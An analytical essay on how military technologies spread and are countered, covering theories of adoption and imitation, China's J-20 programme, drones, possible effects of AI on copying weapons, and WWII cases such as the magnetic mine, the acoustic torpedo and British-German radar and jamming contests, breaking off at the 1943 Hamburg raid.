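For Michael Horowitz, the main difficulty is adopting the technology, which takes both the money to buy or build it and the ability to change recruiting, training and operations. Under his adoption-capacity theory, a new way of fighting spreads slowly if it costs a lot per unit or if armed services must change a great deal to use it. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, he adds that reorganising is especially hard when the change disrupts what a service considers its main task or threatens the status of its elite, such as the fighter pilots in an air force.

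Nuclear weapons are expensive but require little reorganisation. They became easier to get as information spread and more scientists gained experience with them. Suicide bombing costs little but requires a lot of change from a group that has fought in other ways. Horowitz uses this to explain why al-Qaeda adopted it while the older and previously successful Provisional IRA and ETA did not. Carrier warfare is expensive and also requires a lot of reorganisation, and most navies have chosen to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles.

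The Gillis count Horowitz among the scholars who underestimate how hard it is to copy hardware. He and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the article in *Correspondence* (2019), an exchange with the Gillis in the same journal. Despite this dispute, the two theories seem reconcilable. A follower has to be able to make a weapon, pay for it in large numbers and reorganise to use it, and difficulty with any of these can delay adoption. A stealth fighter is very hard to make, but an air force that already flies fighters needs little reorganisation to use it. A rich follower should therefore be able to expand its fleet quickly once it has learned to make the aircraft.

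### When a worse copy is good enough

In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), the political scientist Robert Farley accepted much of the Gillis' case, but thought that it was strongest for very advanced systems and that much of the military technology that spreads is of other kinds. He also pointed out that China was behind only the United States in stealth.

*China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (Gilli and Gilli, The Diplomat, 2019) argues that coming second in stealth aircraft may mean little. A small flaw can decide a fight if it lets the enemy detect the aircraft from further away, and the standard a stealth aircraft has to meet keeps rising as radars improve.

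A follower can remove the leader's advantage even if its stealth fighters would lose a duel with the leader's. It can build more aircraft, give them better missiles, or avoid the leader's fighters and threaten the tankers they depend on for fuel. *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*, Justin Bronk's January 2026 paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes China doing all three. China's aircraft and missiles can now threaten American tankers at 1,000 kilometres or more.

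China's PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles also fly further than their American and European equivalents. In May 2025, Pakistani J-10C fighters, which are Chinese-made and not stealthy, used the export version of the PL-15 against India. They shot down at least one French-made Rafale and one Russian-designed Su-30, and possibly two or three other aircraft. None of these was stealthy, so the fighting is weak evidence of how the missile would perform against an F-22, which a pilot has to find before firing. But it shows that a country can lead in missiles even if its aircraft are less advanced.

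Bronk credits China's electronics and software industry for giving its surface-to-air missiles better sensors than Russia's. This counts against the Gillis' argument that civilian industry no longer helps much with advanced weapons. Civilian industry seems to help a lot with radars and guidance, but much less with fighter engines.

### What has happened since 2019

China had built about 50 J-20s by the end of 2019. *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?* (Newdick, 2026) reports the analyst Andreas Rupprecht's estimate that China had received around 500 by mid-2026. The US Air Force has 185 F-22s, of which 143 are assigned to combat units.

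The estimates of J-20 numbers do not fit together very well. Rupprecht identified the 300th aircraft in autumn 2025, and RUSI put production at around 120 a year. At that rate China would have had about 400 by mid-2026, so either production has risen again, or the 300th aircraft was not a new one when he spotted it, or 500 is too high. Even 400 would be more than twice the number of F-22s. (The F-22 is no longer the main American stealth fighter, however, because the United States and its allies have far more F-35s.)

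The engine took much longer than the airframe. The first production J-20s had Russian engines. Kadidal and Narayanan write in *Chinese WS-15 engine prepared for mass production* that reports of a Chinese stopgap, the WS-10, date to 2022. The intended engine, the WS-15, first flew on a J-20 early that year. Narayanan wrote in *China thrusts forward on military aero-engine development* in July 2024 that China still had much to do, though the gap with foreign engines had begun to narrow. According to 19FortyFive, the WS-15 reached the production line at the start of 2026, after roughly two decades of work.

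The Gillis were therefore right that stolen designs would not quickly give China a good engine. They were too pessimistic about China's later progress, since they repeated an anonymous claim that the engine's problems had no fundamental solution. The WS-15's reliability is harder to judge, because photographs do not show how many hours an engine can run between overhauls.

How long it took China to catch up with the F-22 depends on what counts as catching up:

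| Standard | Date reached | Years after the F-22 entered service |
|---|---|---|
| First J-20s in service | 2016 or 2017 | 11–12 |
| More J-20s than F-22s | 2022 to 2024, depending on the estimate | 17–19 |
| Intended engine in production | Early 2026 | About 20 |
| Equal performance in combat | Not publicly known | Not publicly known |

The few aircraft of 2017 hardly count as fielding, but two hundred certainly do. If copying is the only response counted, the F-22's window of advantage therefore lasted between 11 and 19 years, compared with four to five for the B-29. This supports the Gillis' claim that imitation has become slower, but it also shows how quickly a follower can expand production once it has learned to make the weapon.

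By late 2025, China was also making the smaller J-35 at a low rate, in separate versions for its navy and air force. Two newer crewed designs have flown, a large three-engined aircraft that Western analysts call the J-36 and a smaller one known as the J-50 or J-XDS. Both are almost certainly prototypes. The Gillis have been rightly cautious about such aircraft. In *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?* (2018), they warned that a mock-up of the CH-7, a Chinese stealth drone, gave almost no indication of when China could use one. Seven years later, satellite images showed a different Chinese stealth drone, the GJ-11, still in testing.

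Still, the J-36 and J-50 are not copies of a weapon the United States has already fielded, so a theory about the difficulty of imitation applies less to them. The Gillis argue that know-how comes from designing and building aircraft, and China has been building around 120 J-20s a year, so their argument is now, if anything, a reason to take the J-36 and J-50 seriously. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Weapons, Technology, and Export Controls* (2023) describes China as a successful "fast follower", a state that copies ideas others have proven, quickly and at lower cost, but adds that China now leads in several technologies.

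### Why drones were different

The Gillis' view of drones has held up less well. In the 2019 interview, Mauro Gilli recalled predictions from 2012 to 2016 that drones would be cheap and spread widely, and that drone wars were imminent. He found this "surreal", since the debate on drone warfare had "almost completely faded away". He argued that simple countermeasures could defeat the drones of the day, that reliable drones were harder to build than people thought, and that most countries lacked the communications to use them.

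Russia now sends hundreds of one-way drones at Ukraine alongside its missiles. It got the design from Iran, and American engineers have since imitated it. In June 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb used drones that agents had brought close to Russian air bases. RUSI counts at least seven bombers destroyed, while The Strategist puts the total of damaged and destroyed aircraft in the tens.

Gilli seems to have been thinking mostly of large drones that return to base, like those the United States used for targeted killings. He was right that defenders can jam or shoot down many drones, but this matters less if the drone is cheap enough to waste. No air force would fly fighters if four in ten failed because of bad workmanship, but at that failure rate $50,000 drones would cost about $83,000 for each one that worked, still much less than a cruise missile.

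The Gillis' argument therefore fits weapons that are expensive, that a small fault can ruin, and that resemble nothing made by civilian industry. Jet engines for fighters, quiet submarines, stealth aircraft and some materials for nuclear warheads still seem to qualify. The argument fits poorly when the user can accept many failures, as with one-way drones, or when the hardest parts come from commercial electronics. Advanced missiles are in between, and China has done much better with them than one would expect from the argument.

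### Which of these barriers AI could lower

The Gillis considered whether computers could replace the experience a follower lacks. They concluded that AI could complement human creativity and intuition but not substitute for them. They cite the American F/A-18 fighter, which developed a problem that computer models had not predicted and could do little to solve, so the contractor had to run extensive ground and flight tests.

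Software is probably where this conclusion is weakest today. The Gillis give 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines as an example of a fairly low error rate, and at that rate the F-22's software would contain about 10,000 defects. They considered such software the most challenging part of the aircraft for China to develop. But AI can write code, run it and look for faults thousands of times without access to an aircraft. It still needs an accurate model of how the aircraft behaves, which has to come from wind tunnels and flight tests.

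AI could also help engineers choose among designs. If simulation rules out most of the bad ones, a follower builds fewer prototypes. The Gillis cite the objection that even the most powerful computer cannot explore every possible design, which is true, but a follower does not need to explore them all.

Test time is much harder to reduce. The Gillis say that a 0.1% chance of engine failure is too high for a fighter with one engine. Suppose this means one failure per thousand flights. To be 95% confident that an engine does better, a manufacturer would need about 3,000 flights in a row without a failure. A good simulation could make the engine more likely to pass, and replace some of the flights if engineers had reason to trust it. But that trust would have to come from earlier tests, and a country new to making such engines has run fewer of them.

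AI is also unlikely to replace skilled production soon. Workers still have to cast turbine blades without impurities and tighten the fasteners on a stealth aircraft to within a fraction of a millimetre. American shipyard workers take six to eight years to reach 90% of their best productivity. AI might train workers faster or run some of the machines, but a follower would still need the machines, the materials and a lot of practice.

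AI's effect on tacit knowledge is the hardest to predict. A system that could read decades of test reports, machine settings and engineers' messages might recover much that the blueprints leave out, though not what nobody recorded, which was a large part of the trouble with Fogbank. The leader would benefit first, because it has the records. But if it gathered know-how once scattered among thousands of people into a database or a trained AI model, a spy who could previously have stolen only the drawings might be able to steal much of that know-how too.

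## Why countering a weapon is a different task from copying it

A country that cannot build a good fighter engine may still be able to shoot down the fighter. Copying a weapon requires reproducing every part that makes it work, while a follower can counter it by making just one of those parts fail often enough.

Suppose a missile depends on 20 difficult technologies, and a follower must master all of them to copy it. If the follower has a 95% chance of mastering each one, and the chances are independent, it has only a 36% chance of mastering all 20. To counter the missile, it needs to defeat only one of them. If its engineers have just a 10% chance of finding a way to defeat each technology, again independently, they have an 88% chance of finding a way to defeat at least one. If only five of the technologies are open to attack, that chance falls to 41%.

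Defenders also have problems that copiers don't. A copier can start with one factory, but a navy may have to fit a countermeasure to every ship that the weapon could hit. Learning to shoot down bombers also doesn't give a country bombers of its own.

### What a countermeasure can attack

| What the defender attacks | Intended result | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The enemy cannot find the target | Darkness, camouflage, frequent moves, flying too low for radar |
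| Guidance | The weapon goes to the wrong place | Decoys, noise-makers, radar jamming and chaff (metal strips that reflect radar) |
| Communications | Operators lose contact with the weapon or with each other | Jamming radio links, cutting cables |
| The target's vulnerability | The weapon arrives but does less damage | Armour, dispersal, nets such as those Ukraine hangs against drones |
| The supply of weapons | Fewer weapons reach the front | Bombing bases and factories, blockade, sabotage |
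| The owner's willingness to use it | The owner holds back | Threats of retaliation |

Some countermeasures need very little technology. One missile might destroy ten aircraft parked close together, but if they are at ten airfields the enemy needs at least ten missiles. The owner then needs fuel, mechanics and guards in ten places. In *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs*, the economist Thomas Schelling discusses unpredictability, a countermeasure that needs almost no equipment. Missiles in hardened silos are vulnerable while the lids are open for launch, so their owner can randomise the firing times to stop the enemy from catching many silos open at once.

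The threat of retaliation can cancel out a large improvement in a weapon without disabling the weapon itself. The strategist Colin Gray notes in *Weapons for Strategic Effect* (2001) that the reach of warships grew from about 10 miles in 1910 to about 1,200 in 1960, when submarines began to carry nuclear missiles. He doubts that navies had become much more powerful, because their enemies could retaliate and aircraft and land-based missiles had also improved.

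### Luttwak's paradox

The strategist Edward Luttwak has argued since the 1980s that success in war tends to undo itself. In *Strategy* (2002), a talk about his book of that name, he explained that an army that keeps winning in the same way alarms neutral countries, and that its defeated enemies find new allies. He calls the point beyond which further victories weaken the winner the "culminating point of success".

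*The Logic of War and Peace* (Hood, 2020), a review by an Australian air force engineer, summarises Luttwak's view that a technical advance gives only a brief advantage because rivals counter it, while less remarkable equipment keeps its modest value for longer. Rivals have little reason to spend money on defeating a weapon that barely hurts them, so they put the most effort into countering the most effective ones. Luttwak's extreme example is a "magical" antitank weapon that no countermeasure can defeat. Armies would stop using tanks, leaving the weapon without targets.

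Luttwak also thinks that specialised weapons are easier to counter than general ones. A specialised weapon usually relies on one property of its target or one kind of situation, which the defender can try to change. A more general weapon gives its owner other ways to fight when one stops working.

*The Paradoxes of War*, Steven Postrel's review of the book in Reason, describes Luttwak's main example. In the 1980s some writers wanted NATO to stop Soviet tanks with large numbers of infantry missiles, which looked like a wonder weapon because each cost far less than a tank and would usually destroy one. Bad weather, rough ground and artillery would all have made the missile teams less effective. Without inventing anything, the Soviet army could also have massed its tanks against a few short stretches of the front, overwhelming the teams there while most of the others were too far away to help.

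Luttwak advises keeping several kinds of equipment, including some that engineers consider second best. Warbird Forum's *The paradoxical logic of strategy* quotes a passage saying that engineers rarely see the point of this, although prudence demands it. If an air force has only one type of radar, an enemy who learns to jam it can jam every radar the force has. Keeping several types costs more in spare parts and training.

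### Whether the reaction has to succeed

Luttwak gives a good reason to expect rivals to react, but a much weaker one to expect the reaction to work or be affordable. His theory is hard to disprove because he sets no time limit and allows for an exception when some outside change outweighs the paradox. If a weapon keeps its advantage for thirty years, his supporters can say that the reaction is late or that something else got in the way.

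American air power is an awkward case for the idea that rivals respond to a dominant weapon by finding a counter. According to the Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing*, for about three decades the United States quickly gained control of the air over its enemies, with few or no American casualties. Those enemies had every reason to find a counter, but they were mostly much weaker countries. China, which had far more money, did react.

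Postrel objects that the cycle of action and reaction can settle down. Luttwak imagines a general choosing between a good road and a bad one. The enemy expects the general to take the good road and blocks it, so the bad road becomes the better choice. But if the enemy expects that too, he should block the bad road. In game theory, each side can escape this regress by choosing at random, with probabilities the other can't exploit.

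Suppose that when a road is open, 90% of the general's force gets through on the good road and 60% on the bad one. Nobody gets through on a blocked road, and the enemy can block only one. The general's best plan is to take the good road 40% of the time, and the enemy's is to block it 60% of the time. On average, 36% of the force gets through, compared with 30% if both roads were bad. Paving one road lets 50% more troops through when that road is open, but the enemy's reaction reduces the overall gain to 20%. The gain shrinks but doesn't disappear or turn into a loss, as Luttwak's language of reversal might suggest it would.

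A study by the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank, examined military networks that rely on electronics. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it found that the two sides countered each other faster and faster until one lost or moved to a new kind of competition. For example, Soviet-style air defences became so costly to fight in Vietnam that the United States turned to stealth.

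### The German magnetic mine of 1939

A typical naval mine in 1939 floated on a mooring cable and exploded when a ship struck it. The German magnetic mine lay on the seabed and exploded when the steel of a passing ship changed the magnetic field around it. When war broke out, all of Britain's minesweepers were equipped to clear only moored mines.

Ships began to sink off the English east coast in the first week of September. On 16 September an underwater explosion damaged the *City of Paris* without piercing her hull, which confirmed that the Germans had a mine that worked without contact. Mines of all types had sunk 19 merchant ships by the end of October, and they sank another 27 in November and 33 in December. At one point in November, only one of the three deep-water channels into the Thames was open.

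Britain could not design a reliable way to clear the German mines until it knew exactly what magnetic change set them off. On 23 November a naval officer, John Ouvry, took apart a mine that an aircraft had dropped on mudflats at Shoeburyness. The mine responded to a change in the vertical part of the magnetic field. Britain's own magnetic mine responded to how fast the horizontal part changed, so a sweep that worked against British mines would not necessarily work against German ones.

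Britain had therefore taken about eleven weeks from the first sinkings to find out what it needed. It then built the LL sweep, in which ships towed long electric cables whose magnetic field set off the mines. It also degaussed ships, mostly by running current through cables around the hull to cancel much of their magnetism. Neither method gave full protection. In one week in the spring of 1940, LL sweeps exploded five mines off Portland, Dover and the nearby Downs, but mines sank two degaussed ships.

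Experience building a weapon helps in countering it, even if the two tasks differ. Britain reacted so quickly partly because it had already built magnetic mines, which it laid off Belgium in 1918, and had tested a magnetic sweep in July 1939. According to The Engineer's *November 1945*, the research behind Britain's newer mines also included studies of ships' magnetism that later became the basis for degaussing.

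The countermeasures took a lot of labour and equipment. Degaussing took about as much effort as arming the whole merchant navy. It used enormous amounts of electric cable, added to the load on crowded shipyards, and eventually required facilities at major ports around the world. The Admiralty also asked for 2,000 more men and 200 ships for minesweeping, according to Time's *At Sea Quiet but Fierce*. Minesweeping was dangerous. Stanley (2020), a retired naval officer, reports that Britain lost 214 sweepers while clearing 28,000 mines in the First World War, or about one for every 130 mines.

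Germany could also make minesweeping harder by mixing mines that responded to opposite magnetic polarities, so that crews had to sweep the same water twice.

One of the most useful responses, turning off coastal lights, had nothing to do with magnetism. Britain had kept the lights on for its own ships, but they also helped German submarines and surface ships place their mines accurately. On 21 November it put out the lights in the Thames estuary and stopped traffic there at night, and losses in the approaches eased at once. The Air Ministry also wanted bombers to patrol over the bases of the minelaying seaplanes, but the Cabinet would not let them drop bombs.

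### The German acoustic torpedo of 1943

The German T5 torpedo steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers. Its main targets were convoy escorts, which were hard to hit with an ordinary torpedo because they were small and fast and often headed straight for the submarine. Their speed also made them loud, which helped the T5 find them.

*Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, a chapter of Sternhell and Thorndike's *Antisubmarine Warfare in World War II* (1946), gives the US Navy's account. This time the defenders began work on a countermeasure before the weapon appeared. By early 1943, Allied intelligence knew that Germany was producing an acoustic torpedo. By July the United States was making FXR, a noise-maker adapted from equipment for sweeping acoustic mines. It was a pair of parallel steel bars that banged together as a ship towed them. Britain was developing a similar system,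 Foxer.

U-boats first used the new acoustic torpedoes on 20–22 September 1943, against two Atlantic convoys. They sank three escorts and damaged a fourth, hitting at least three of the four with the new torpedoes. Gregory writes in *Under Water Warfare*, on a personal naval history site, that the Foxer noise-maker became available within two weeks. Escorts had noise-makers in useful numbers by the end of the year. The U-boats' advantage therefore lasted between two weeks and about three months, depending on how many ships needed the equipment to end it.

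Designing the noise-maker was harder than making a loud noise. The torpedo's hydrophones (underwater microphones) picked up sound from the left and right, and the torpedo turned towards the louder side. A loud enough noise-maker behind the ship would attract it, but it might pass over the noise-maker and keep going. If it could not detect sound from behind, it would then detect only the ship ahead.

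British engineers dealt with this danger by towing two noise-makers side by side, so that a torpedo passing one would still detect the other. The equipment was heavy and hard to handle. American engineers thought a torpedo could probably still detect a noise-maker after passing it, so one would be enough.

In June 1944 the US Navy captured the submarine U-505 with two T5 torpedoes aboard. Measurements showed that the torpedoes were much less sensitive to sounds from behind than the Americans had assumed. Yet in 20 test runs that October, the single noise-maker gave good protection, partly by accident. Engineers could not explain why until after the war, when they found that its sharp, irregular sound upset the torpedo's steering, making it swing so far from side to side that it never passed directly over the noise-maker.

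The noise-maker made an escort's job harder. The towline limited turning, and the sound gave submarines early warning and interfered with the escort's sonar, mostly behind the ship according to a Royal Australian Navy (1943) report. Gregory puts the top speed for towing Foxer at about 15 knots, though later American equipment worked at up to 25. Captains also had to avoid pointing the ship within 20 degrees of the submarine, because a torpedo heading for the noise-maker from that direction could hit the ship on the way.

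Instead of using the equipment, a captain could slow from 15 knots to 7, which cut the range at which a T5 could home on the ship to about a fifth. But that made the ship an easier target for ordinary torpedoes. A ship moving faster than about 20 knots could outrun a T5 fired from most directions, but few escorts could keep up that speed.

Nobody knows exactly how well the noise-makers worked. Sternhell and Thorndike list 32 probable T5 hits on antisubmarine ships. Seven of the ships were towing noise-makers and 22 probably had no protection. These figures don't give a success rate, because the Allies did not record most of the torpedoes that missed. Gregory cites German records of 464 firings and 77 hits, or about 17%, but duds and bad aim must account for some of the misses. U-boat commanders also reportedly had orders not to fire at a ship towing a noise-maker unless they were almost directly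 behind it. If they obeyed, the noise-maker protected some ships without deceiving a torpedo.

Germany developed a counter-countermeasure, the T11. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, describes it as an improved T5 that Foxer affected less.

### Cost exchange

The cost exchange compares what a defender spends to remove a weapon's effect with what the attacker spends to restore it. For example, an attacker might have 100 missiles that cost $1 million each and hit their targets 80% of the time. The defender doesn't know which of its 1,000 possible targets the attacker will choose, so it buys a $50,000 decoy for each. The decoys reduce the expected number of hits from 80 to 40.

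The result depends on how many targets need protection and how cheaply the attacker can adapt:

| Situation | Defender spends | Attacker spends to get back to 80 hits | Attacker's cost per $1 of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets, attacker buys 100 more missiles | $50 million | $100 million | $2.00 |
| 5,000 targets, attacker buys 100 more missiles | $250 million | $100 million | $0.40 |
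| 1,000 targets, attacker improves its missiles for $200,000 each | $50 million | $20 million | $0.40 |

A defence can be worth buying even when it costs more than the attack it counters. If each target is worth $10 million, preventing 40 hits saves $400 million, which justifies even the $250 million defence as long as the attacker does not adapt.

Britain almost certainly spent more on countering the magnetic mine than Germany spent on the mines. Germany laid about 470 of them in the first three months of the war. In November 1939 the Admiralty planned a barrage of 181,000 mines for nearly £20 million, or about £110 per mine. Even if each German mine cost ten times as much, the total would be only about £500,000, much less than the cost of equipping a merchant fleet against them. But Britain depended on imports, and closing the port of London would have cost it far more than the countermeasures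 did.

### Weapons that are expensive to counter

A leader can try to choose weapons that force its rival into a bad exchange. The usual example is the American B-1 bomber. An article in National Security Journal describes the B-1B, which entered service in the mid-1980s, as designed to fly fast and low beneath Soviet radar coverage.

Low-flying aircraft are hard to detect from a distance because the Earth's curvature hides them from ground radar. A radar on a ten-metre mast can detect an aircraft flying at 10,000 metres from up to about 425 kilometres away, but one flying at 60 metres from only about 45 kilometres. To watch a long border for low-flying bombers, a country therefore needs roughly nine times as many of these radars as it would for high-flying ones, or aircraft that carry radar and look down.

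Andrew Krepinevich and two colleagues at CSBA argue that the B-1 imposed disproportionate costs on the Soviet military and made it invest in air defence "at the expense of offensive capabilities". If so, the bomber was useful though it never attacked the Soviet Union, even if the defences would have worked.

This is plausible, but it is hard to tell how much of the Soviet spending on air defence the B-1 caused. The Soviet Union had spent heavily on it for decades before the B-1, and it also had to prepare for low-flying American cruise missiles. Brookings' *Winning the Peace* (2016) says that people in the Pentagon used "cost imposition" to mean different things, and that its advocates did not explain well how it works.

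The leader can also exhaust its own resources. The Defense and Freedom blog post *countermeasures badly underrated* (2009) cites an estimate that Britain's wartime bombing of Germany cost £2.78 billion and contributed to Britain's postwar poverty. It argues that the campaign contributed most by forcing Germany to spend resources on defending itself. Anyone making this kind of argument has to count what both sides spent.

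### When no adequate countermeasure appears

A partial defence is inadequate if even a few successful attacks would be unbearable. A noise-maker that diverts nine out of ten torpedoes works very well, but a defence that stops nine out of ten nuclear warheads would still let ten through in an attack with a hundred.

The defender may also be unable to give up what the weapon exploits. A navy can reduce its ships' magnetism and slow their propellers, but it cannot make them silent and still get convoys across the Atlantic in time. Luttwak's imaginary army could abandon its tanks only if it had another way to fight.

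Sometimes the attacker prepares a way past a defence before the defender has finished building it. CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* reports that American researchers were studying decoys and other ways for missiles to get past defences by 1960, and that the work sped up in 1961 as intelligence estimates of Soviet missile defence changed. A defender who needs years to build a system is at a disadvantage if the attacker can defeat it with a cheap addition to an existing missile.

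Not knowing how a weapon works can also delay the defender. Britain knew in September 1939 that it was probably facing magnetic mines, but it still needed an intact one to learn exactly what would set one off.

The leader may also win before the countermeasure is ready. Luttwak himself says surprise matters because, for a time, the enemy is not reacting. Germany began the war with only about 1,500 magnetic mines and could make very few more in the first months. If it had waited until it had 20,000, roughly its stock of contact mines, it might have closed the port of London before anyone found a mine on the mudflats.

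## Radar and electronic warfare from 1940 to 1982

Germany's magnetic mines and acoustic torpedoes each worked well for a few weeks or months before the Allies countered them. In the air war over Europe, Britain and Germany went through the same cycle of weapon and countermeasure at least ten times in five years. Much of this was electronic warfare, the use of radio energy to detect, jam or deceive an enemy's radar, navigation and communications, and the defence against such methods. The cycle was fast partly because engineers can often defeat or rescue a radio device by changing its frequency, which is much quicker than redesigning an aircraft.

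### How radio beams and radar work

Bomber crews flying at night over a blacked-out country could easily miss a whole city. In June and July 1941, fewer than 7% of British crews came within five miles of their targets on moonless nights, according to *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute*, an essay by RAF officer O'Dell.

A ground station can guide a bomber crew by transmitting two narrow radio beams in almost the same direction, one carrying dots and the other dashes. Where the beams overlap, the dots fill the gaps between the dashes and the crew hears a steady tone. The crew hears dots if the aircraft drifts to one side and dashes if it drifts to the other. A second station sends another beam across the aircraft's path, and the crew drops its bombs on reaching it.

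A radar sends out short pulses of radio waves and times the echoes. Radio waves travel 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if an echo returns after 0.8 thousandths, the pulse has travelled 240 kilometres there and back, and the target is 120 kilometres away. The direction of the antenna gives the bearing.

A radar pulse spreads out on its way to the target, and the echo spreads out again on its way back. Doubling the distance therefore cuts the signal reaching the target to a quarter and the echo reaching the radar to a sixteenth. This helps anyone trying to counter a radar. An aircraft with a simple receiver can often detect the radar from further away than the radar can detect the aircraft. A fairly weak jammer can also drown out the echo, because its signal makes the trip only once.

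### The German bombing beams

Germany's first beam system, Knickebein ("crooked leg"), worked with the blind-landing receiver that German bombers already carried. According to NSA's *Beams from Germany*, British listeners intercepted a message on 5 June 1940 that mentioned "Knickebein" and "Kleve", a town in western Germany. R. V. Jones, the physicist in charge of scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, combined the message with evidence from prisoners and captured equipment and concluded that Germany had a beam for bombing at night.

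A leading expert on radio waves objected that such short waves could not bend far enough round the Earth to reach a bomber over England. In his lecture *Scientific Intelligence* (1947), Jones recalls that the flight to look for the beam was nearly cancelled because of this objection, and went ahead only because Churchill had ordered it. On 21 June a small RAF aircraft found the beam. It was less than half a mile wide and passed over Derby, where Rolls-Royce made aircraft engines.

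Engineers made the first jammers from hospital diathermy sets, which heat body tissue with radio waves, and put some in police stations. They also found ways to retransmit the German signals so a crew heard the steady tone over too wide an area or met the cross-beam too early.

Accounts differ on when the jamming began to work. O'Dell dates the growing disruption of the beams from November 1940, but Jones says there were enough jammers when the main night offensive began, around the start of September. *The Blitz*, a chapter of the RAF's official history, supports Jones, since it says German pilots thoroughly distrusted Knickebein by November. If Jones is right, Knickebein never gave the Germans an advantage in the campaign that mattered most.

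Germany's second system, X-Gerät ("X apparatus"), used a much narrower guide beam and three cross-beams. The last two crossed the bomber's path 10 and 5 kilometres before the bomb-release point. A clock measured how long the bomber took to fly from one to the other, counted off the same time again and released the bombs automatically. This allowed for the wind's effect on the bomber's speed over the ground.

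Only one unit, Kampfgruppe 100, had X-Gerät, so it went ahead of the other bombers and marked the target with fires. On the night of 14 November 1940 it led a force of 437 aircraft to Coventry. The British had jammers tuned to the right radio frequency, but they had measured the audible tone as 1,500 cycles per second instead of 2,000. A human listener might not have noticed the difference in a noisy aircraft, but the German equipment had a filter that blocked the British tone. Engineers found the mistake when they examined equipment from a bomber that had crashed on the English coast. Jones dates the defeat of X-Gerät to January 1941, two months after Coventry.

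The British also tried to disrupt the clock's timing with a false third cross-beam, one kilometre after the second. The clock would then count off the time for one kilometre instead of five, and the bombs would fall about eight kilometres short. This was hard to arrange because the Germans had learned to switch on their beams as late as possible.

The third system, Y-Gerät, needed only one beam. Equipment in the bomber sent the ground station's signal back, and the station worked out the aircraft's distance from the delay. Jones had guessed the method months earlier, with help from the Oslo Report, a description of German military technology that an anonymous German had sent to the British in November 1939. British engineers used an idle BBC television transmitter to retransmit the returning signal, which made the measured distance wrong. When Germany first relied on Y-Gerät to mark a target,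 in early 1941, its crews found that the British were already jamming it.

Jamming protected cities without destroying many bombers. According to *The Blitz*, Germany flew more than 12,000 night sorties between early September and mid-November 1940 and lost aircraft on fewer than 1% of them. British night fighters improved once ground radar could direct them towards a bomber and their own radar could find it at close range. They claimed to have shot down three bombers in January 1941 and 96 in May, but the defences as a whole claimed aircraft on only about 3.5% of German sorties in May. The campaign ended mainly because Germany moved its bombers east to attack the Soviet Union.

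### The Kammhuber Line and the bomber stream

By then Britain was bombing Germany at night, partly because of German radar. Early in the war, a radar called Freya had warned German fighters of daylight raids, and some of those raids lost up to half their bombers. Freya could detect aircraft 75 miles away but could not measure their height. A second radar, Würzburg, had a range of only about 25 miles but gave very accurate positions and heights.

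Josef Kammhuber, who ran Germany's night fighters, organised Freya and Würzburg radars into a line of zones, each about 20 miles wide. Freya gave the first warning. One Würzburg then tracked a bomber while another tracked a fighter, and a controller on the ground directed the fighter by radio until its pilot could see the bomber. In February 1942, the fighters also began to carry their own small radar, Lichtenstein.

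British bomber losses rose from 2.5% of sorties over the previous winter to 3.7% between February and May 1942, and to about 5% from June. RAF studies had found that a 5% loss rate sustained for three months made a bomber force unacceptably less effective, and that 7% made it ineffective. At 5% per raid, a crew has a 21% chance of surviving 30 raids.

A zone could handle only a few interceptions at once, which was enough while British bombers crossed the line separately over many hours. In March 1942 the RAF began full use of Gee, a radio navigation system that let crews fix their own position and so stay close enough together to cross one zone in a "bomber stream". About a thousand bombers attacked Cologne on 30 May 1942 within 150 minutes, whereas earlier raids had taken more than seven hours. A zone that could manage six interceptions an hour would have time for 42 in seven hours but only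 15 in 150 minutes.

The three waves over Cologne lost 4.8%, 4.1% and 1.9% of their aircraft, as one would expect if the defences were gradually being overwhelmed. This was only one raid, and something else could have protected the last wave. But the idea of overwhelming the defences was sound, and it required no jamming or knowledge of how the German radars worked.

Germany started jamming Gee within months, and by August the jamming had made Gee much less useful over occupied Europe. Crews could still use it well enough to form a stream. Losses nevertheless rose to an average of 4.5% between August and December as more German fighters received radar.

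### The Bruneval raid and the first jammers

The British needed technical details to attack the radars themselves. Jones's staff noticed a speck near Bruneval, on the French coast, and checked several photographs to make sure it was not dust. A pilot then photographed it from low altitude and confirmed that it was a Würzburg. In February 1942 British paratroops landed there, and Flight Sergeant Cox, a radio mechanic, took the radar apart in the dark under fire.

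The British learned from the captured parts and later reconnaissance that German radars worked in no more than three frequency ranges. They first used an airborne jammer called Mandrel on 6 December 1942, during a raid on Mannheim. It jammed Freya and other early-warning radars but not the Würzburg. British radio operators also used Tinsel, a microphone in the bomber's engine compartment, to broadcast engine noise on the frequencies German controllers used to talk to their pilots.

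The RAF lost 3.7% of its bombers that night, somewhat below its recent average. Germany then had to modify its early-warning radars one by one to work on other frequencies.

### Why both sides held back chaff

The Würzburg's main weakness was that strips of metal foil could produce the same echo as an aircraft. A strip reflects radio waves especially well if it is half a wavelength long, so strips of about 27 centimetres worked well against the Würzburg's 53.5-centimetre waves. A bundle of them spread into a cloud that looked like another bomber on the radar screen. The British called the strips Window, and people now call them chaff.

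British researchers had suggested chaff, strips dropped from aircraft to blind radar, by 1937 and had a practical design by 1942. German researchers tested their own version at about the same time. Each side feared that using chaff would teach the other to use it, since anybody could pick up the strips from the ground and measure them. Britain worried that German bombers would then use it to blind British radars.

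Britain and Germany both kept chaff secret, but British engineers modified their own radars to reduce its effect. Göring, the head of the German air force, was so alarmed by the German tests in 1942 that he forbade further experiments, even ones aimed at finding a defence. O'Dell quotes him as saying of radio aids, "I don't like boxes with coils".

Jones learned in December 1942 that the Germans already knew about chaff, which the British called Window, so Britain could no longer keep the idea secret. He had trouble convincing Bomber Command, which thought most of its losses came from anti-aircraft guns. On 9 May 1943 a German crew defected to Scotland with a working Lichtenstein radar, and the British confirmed that Window would affect it too. Churchill approved the use of Window from July.

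### Hamburg and the German recovery

Early on 25 July 1943, 746 bombers on their way to Hamburg began dropping 92 million strips of Window. The radar echoes resembled those of 11,000 aircraft. Radar-guided searchlights wandered across the sky, and controllers could not direct their fighters.
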